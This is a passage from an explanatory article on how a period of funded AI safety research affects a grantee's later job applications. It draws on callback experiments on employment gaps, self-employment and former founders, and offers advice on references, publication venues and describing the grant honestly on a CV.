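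The callback rate for job applicants fell from about 7% after one month out of work to about 4% after eight, and further months made almost no difference. If employers treated a grant like unemployment, a nine-month grant would reduce callbacks about as much as a two-year one.

The drop was larger in cities with strong job markets. Kroft and colleagues think employers may take a long gap as a sign that others have already turned the applicant down, which is more worrying when jobs are plentiful. Suppose a strong applicant has a chance *a* of finding a job each month and a weak one has a smaller chance *b*. Among people still looking after *t* months, the ratio of strong to weak applicants is

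initial ratio × ((1 − *a*) / (1 − *b*))ᵗ

For an invented example, start with equal numbers of each. If *a* is 30% and *b* is 15%, only 17% of those still looking after eight months are strong applicants. In a weak market, where the chances are 10% and 5%, 39% are. (This simple version doesn't explain why callbacks stop falling after eight months.)

Employers may read a long gap in employment as a sign that other employers have turned the applicant down. That reasoning doesn't apply to the months of a grant if the grantee wasn't looking for a job, but an employer can only leave those months out if the CV makes clear what the person was doing. Any months of searching after the grant ends would still count against them.

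Other experiments have produced very different results. The table gives the US result along with four from Europe.

| Applicants and jobs | Comparison | Difference in callbacks |
|---|---|---|
| US, sales, customer service and administration | Eight months out of work against one month | About 45% fewer |
| Sweden, jobs at several skill levels | Nine months out of work against no long gap | About 20% fewer, with no penalty in high-skill jobs |
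| Belgium, male graduates | One year unemployed after university against none | About 19% fewer |
| Switzerland, women | Two and a half years out of work against employed | 51 percentage points lower |
| UK, women in eight occupations | Two and a half years out of work against employed | About 2 percentage points lower, not statistically significant |

*Facilitating return to the labour market with a novel CV format intervention* (Nicks, Hardy and colleagues, 2021) reviews the Swedish, Belgian and Swiss results. The Swiss experiment was small, with 628 applications. The Swedish result is more encouraging for grantees, because employers there didn't penalise past gaps or current gaps of less than six months. If this is true more widely, the grant period matters most in the first job search afterwards and much less once the person has another job.

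The UK trial is more relevant than the American experiment because it included software engineers. Nicks and colleagues applied for 9,022 jobs between October 2019 and March 2020, always as a woman, and sent each employer one of four versions of a CV. One showed a current job, and another showed an unexplained gap of two and a half years. In the third, the applicant explained that she had left work to look after her children. The last listed the number of years she had spent in each job instead of the dates.

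Kristal, Nicks and colleagues report in *Reducing discrimination against job seekers with and without employment gaps* that the CV listing years worked instead of employment dates got the most callbacks, about 15% more than the CV with an unexplained gap and 8% more than the one with no gap. In a follow-up online experiment, reviewers who saw years instead of dates also remembered more of the applicant's experience, recalling an average of 9.4 out of 10 years, compared with 8.4 for the ordinary CV.

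The penalty for the gap itself was small. The callback rate was about 35%, and the 2-point difference in the table has a margin of error of nearly 3 points. The true penalty could therefore be almost 5 points, or about 13% fewer callbacks, but it is probably much smaller than the 45% drop in the American experiment.

Explaining the employment gap made no difference to callbacks, even though HR professionals tell interviewers they prefer an explanation. AI safety employers' survey answers may differ from their hiring decisions in the same way.

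### How other employers treat self-employment

Grantees can fill the gap by calling themselves independent researchers, but employers may then see them as self-employed. Koellinger, Mell and colleagues ran a UK experiment, described in *Self-employed but looking*, in which pairs of equally qualified applicants applied for the same human resource management vacancies. Those who had been self-employed systematically got fewer responses. Quartz's *Entrepreneurs need not apply* reports that the self-employed received almost two-thirds fewer interview requests.

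The experiment closest to a typical grantee's situation is about former company founders. For *The Evaluation of Founder Failure and Success by Hiring Firms*, Botelho and Chang (2023) sent 2,400 applications for software engineering jobs in the United States. Founders got callbacks on about 14% of applications, compared with 24% for applicants who had never started a company, a 43% reduction.

Founders whose companies had succeeded got 33% fewer callbacks than those whose companies had failed. Success should have helped if employers mainly doubted founders' ability, so Botelho and Chang conclude that employers worried more about whether founders would fit in and stay. Older firms accounted for the penalty.

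An employer could worry that someone who spent a year choosing their own research questions won't stay. A web company, for example, may think that an applicant with an impressive alignment paper will leave as soon as another grant comes through. If so, more evidence of research ability won't help much, and the grantee would do better to explain why they want the job.

Experience may protect some applicants from the penalty for self-employment. Asanov and Mavlikeeva (2026), in *Is Self-Employment a Career Trap?*, used more than 8,000 fictitious CVs and found that self-employed applicants got fewer callbacks across industries and skill groups. The drop was concentrated in jobs for associate professionals without managerial duties, where callbacks fell by 28%. In a 2025 working paper, they also found that the penalty grew with the length of self-employment. A former team leader who takes a six-month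 grant may therefore face a smaller penalty than a junior developer who spends three years on grants.

### Why the results transfer only partly

Most applicants in the gap experiments had no work to show from their time away. Kroft and colleagues deliberately left the gap unexplained, as had about 95% of the unemployed people whose real CVs they collected. Childcare explains a gap but doesn't usually produce code that a software company can review. A grantee with a paper and a repository has something closer to a work history, which should help, although none of these experiments measured how much.

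Founders did badly even though they had a work history. But a founder has run a business, while a grantee may have spent the year on exactly the programming or machine learning that a job requires. The applicants were looking for entry-level jobs, so the results may not apply to someone with ten years of experience.

Callbacks also measure only the first stage of hiring. The Behavioural Insights Team, which ran the UK trial, says recruiters spend less than ten seconds screening a CV, which is too little time to open a repository or look up a fund. An applicant who gets past the recruiter has a much better chance to explain the grant. Botelho advises former founders to think about how to use their networks (Moser, *Interview with IOM Best Entrepreneurship Paper Award*), and the same advice would suit grantees.

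A direct test would be fairly easy to design for ordinary software jobs. Researchers could send employers the same CV with either a nine-month research grant or a nine-month job. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in callbacks from 24% to 19%, they would need about

7.84 × (0.24 × 0.76 + 0.19 × 0.81) / 0.05² ≈ 1,050

applications for each version, or 2,100 in total. This is fewer than Botelho and Chang sent.

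The same test wouldn't work for AI safety organisations. The 80,000 Hours job board had just over 300 AI safety roles, and many of the teams are small. Fake applications would waste their time, and they might well notice that nobody had heard of the applicant. Researchers could instead ask hiring managers to rate CVs that the managers know are invented. Kristal and colleagues did something similar online, though such ratings may not match real hiring decisions.

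### Making the work recognisable

An employer who doesn't know a grantee can judge a year of their research more easily if someone else has already checked part of it. For AI safety organisations, the best check is a reference, provided that the referee has seen the work and the employer knows how generous the referee usually is. MATS Research's interviewees suggested that mentors rate fellows on research judgement, speed, communication and independence. Grantees could ask their own mentors for the same ratings. A grant manager who has read only the application and final report can confirm little more than that the grant existed.

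Named collaborators help because an employer may know one of them, though the grantee should still state their own part. Code is useful evidence when other people run it, report problems and get answers. A repository that nobody has updated since the grant ended shows that the grantee can write a program, but not that they can maintain one.

A host organisation gives outside employers a name they can recognise. Some grantees can arrange a visiting position at a university or work with a nonprofit research group, as several of the sparse autoencoder researchers did with EleutherAI. The CV should still make clear who paid for the work and who supervised it. BlueDot's terms rule out any employment relationship, so a grantee who lists BlueDot as an employer could be caught making a false claim if anyone checks.

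Some recipients ask their funder not to name them, so employers can't find their grants on a public list. These recipients can show the grant agreement if necessary, but those who wanted to hide a link to effective altruism may prefer to describe the research without naming the funder.

### Forum posts, preprints and peer review

Researchers disagree about whether to publish alignment work in academic journals and at conferences. Many publish preprints, which are papers put online before peer review, or write posts on LessWrong and its more selective offshoot, the Alignment Forum.

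The main argument for posting research on a forum rather than submitting it to a conference is speed. Marius Hobbhahn told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he considers a very long time in frontier AI. Someone on a six-month grant might not get a decision until after the money has run out. Peer review in computer science can also be poor, since some overworked reviewers leave the reviewing to ChatGPT. Forum readers often respond quickly and in detail, which is valuable to a person without colleagues.

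Critics say that a small community doesn't scrutinise its own ideas enough. Some researchers in natural language processing complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability ignore mainstream academic work and so reinvent existing methods. David Krueger has written that certain claims on LessWrong make some established academics think its users are very confident and know very little. That reputation could hurt a grantee who relies on forum posts, even if their own posts are careful.

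A grantee looking for a job has to think about who will read the work. A good forum post may be enough for an AI safety organisation whose staff use the forum. Membership of the Alignment Forum may also impress them, because it requires the trust of existing members. Employers outside AI safety are unlikely to know what membership means.

Preprints are more widely recognized than posts because machine learning researchers of all kinds use them. Adam Gleave told Transformer that people have usually seen a conference's big papers on Twitter before the conference. A lab's research team can therefore judge a preprint without waiting for reviewers. A recruiter at a bank probably can't, but may understand that independent experts accepted a peer-reviewed paper.

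Krueger reported in 2023 that researchers outside academia gave him three main reasons for not publishing in the usual venues: they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, they didn't know how to write machine learning papers, or they were too busy. The first is a reasonable excuse for someone with a secure job at a well-known nonprofit, but a bad one for a grantee who needs a stranger to hire them. In most cases, the grantee should post a preprint as soon as it is ready and submit the same paper to a conference or workshop. That takes extra writing time, so it makes less sense for a small result or for someone who has already found a job.

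### The same nine months on two CVs

Suppose that a web developer spends January to September 2026 on a research grant. Everything in this example is invented. The developer could describe the period like this:

> January–September 2026: Independent study in AI alignment.

Or like this:

> January–September 2026: Research project on detecting errors in AI-written code, funded by a grant from a charitable research fund. Met weekly with a supervisor, a university lecturer in computer science who is available as a reference. Co-wrote a paper accepted at a machine learning conference workshop, and designed and ran all the experiments. Maintain the project's public code, which two other research groups use.

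An AI safety organisation could do little with the first entry except ask for more information. With the second, it could ask the supervisor how much help the developer had needed. A frontier lab could read the code and see whether the developer answers other users' questions.

A web company may not care about the research, but its recruiter would see that the developer had funding and a supervisor and kept programming. The recruiter may still wonder whether the developer wants to return to web development. A sentence in the cover letter could address that, for example by saying that the developer missed building products for ordinary users.

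The developer could also replace the dates with "nine months". Applicants in the UK trial gave lengths instead of dates for every job on the CV, but changing only the grant entry might draw attention to it. Some application forms ask for dates anyway.

Better wording alone isn't enough. If the developer had only read textbooks, the second entry would be dishonest, and the best alternative would be to describe what they learned and link to a small project that uses it. A grantee who wants to write the second entry should look for a supervisor in the first few weeks, because a supervisor who starts in month eight can't say much about the first seven months.
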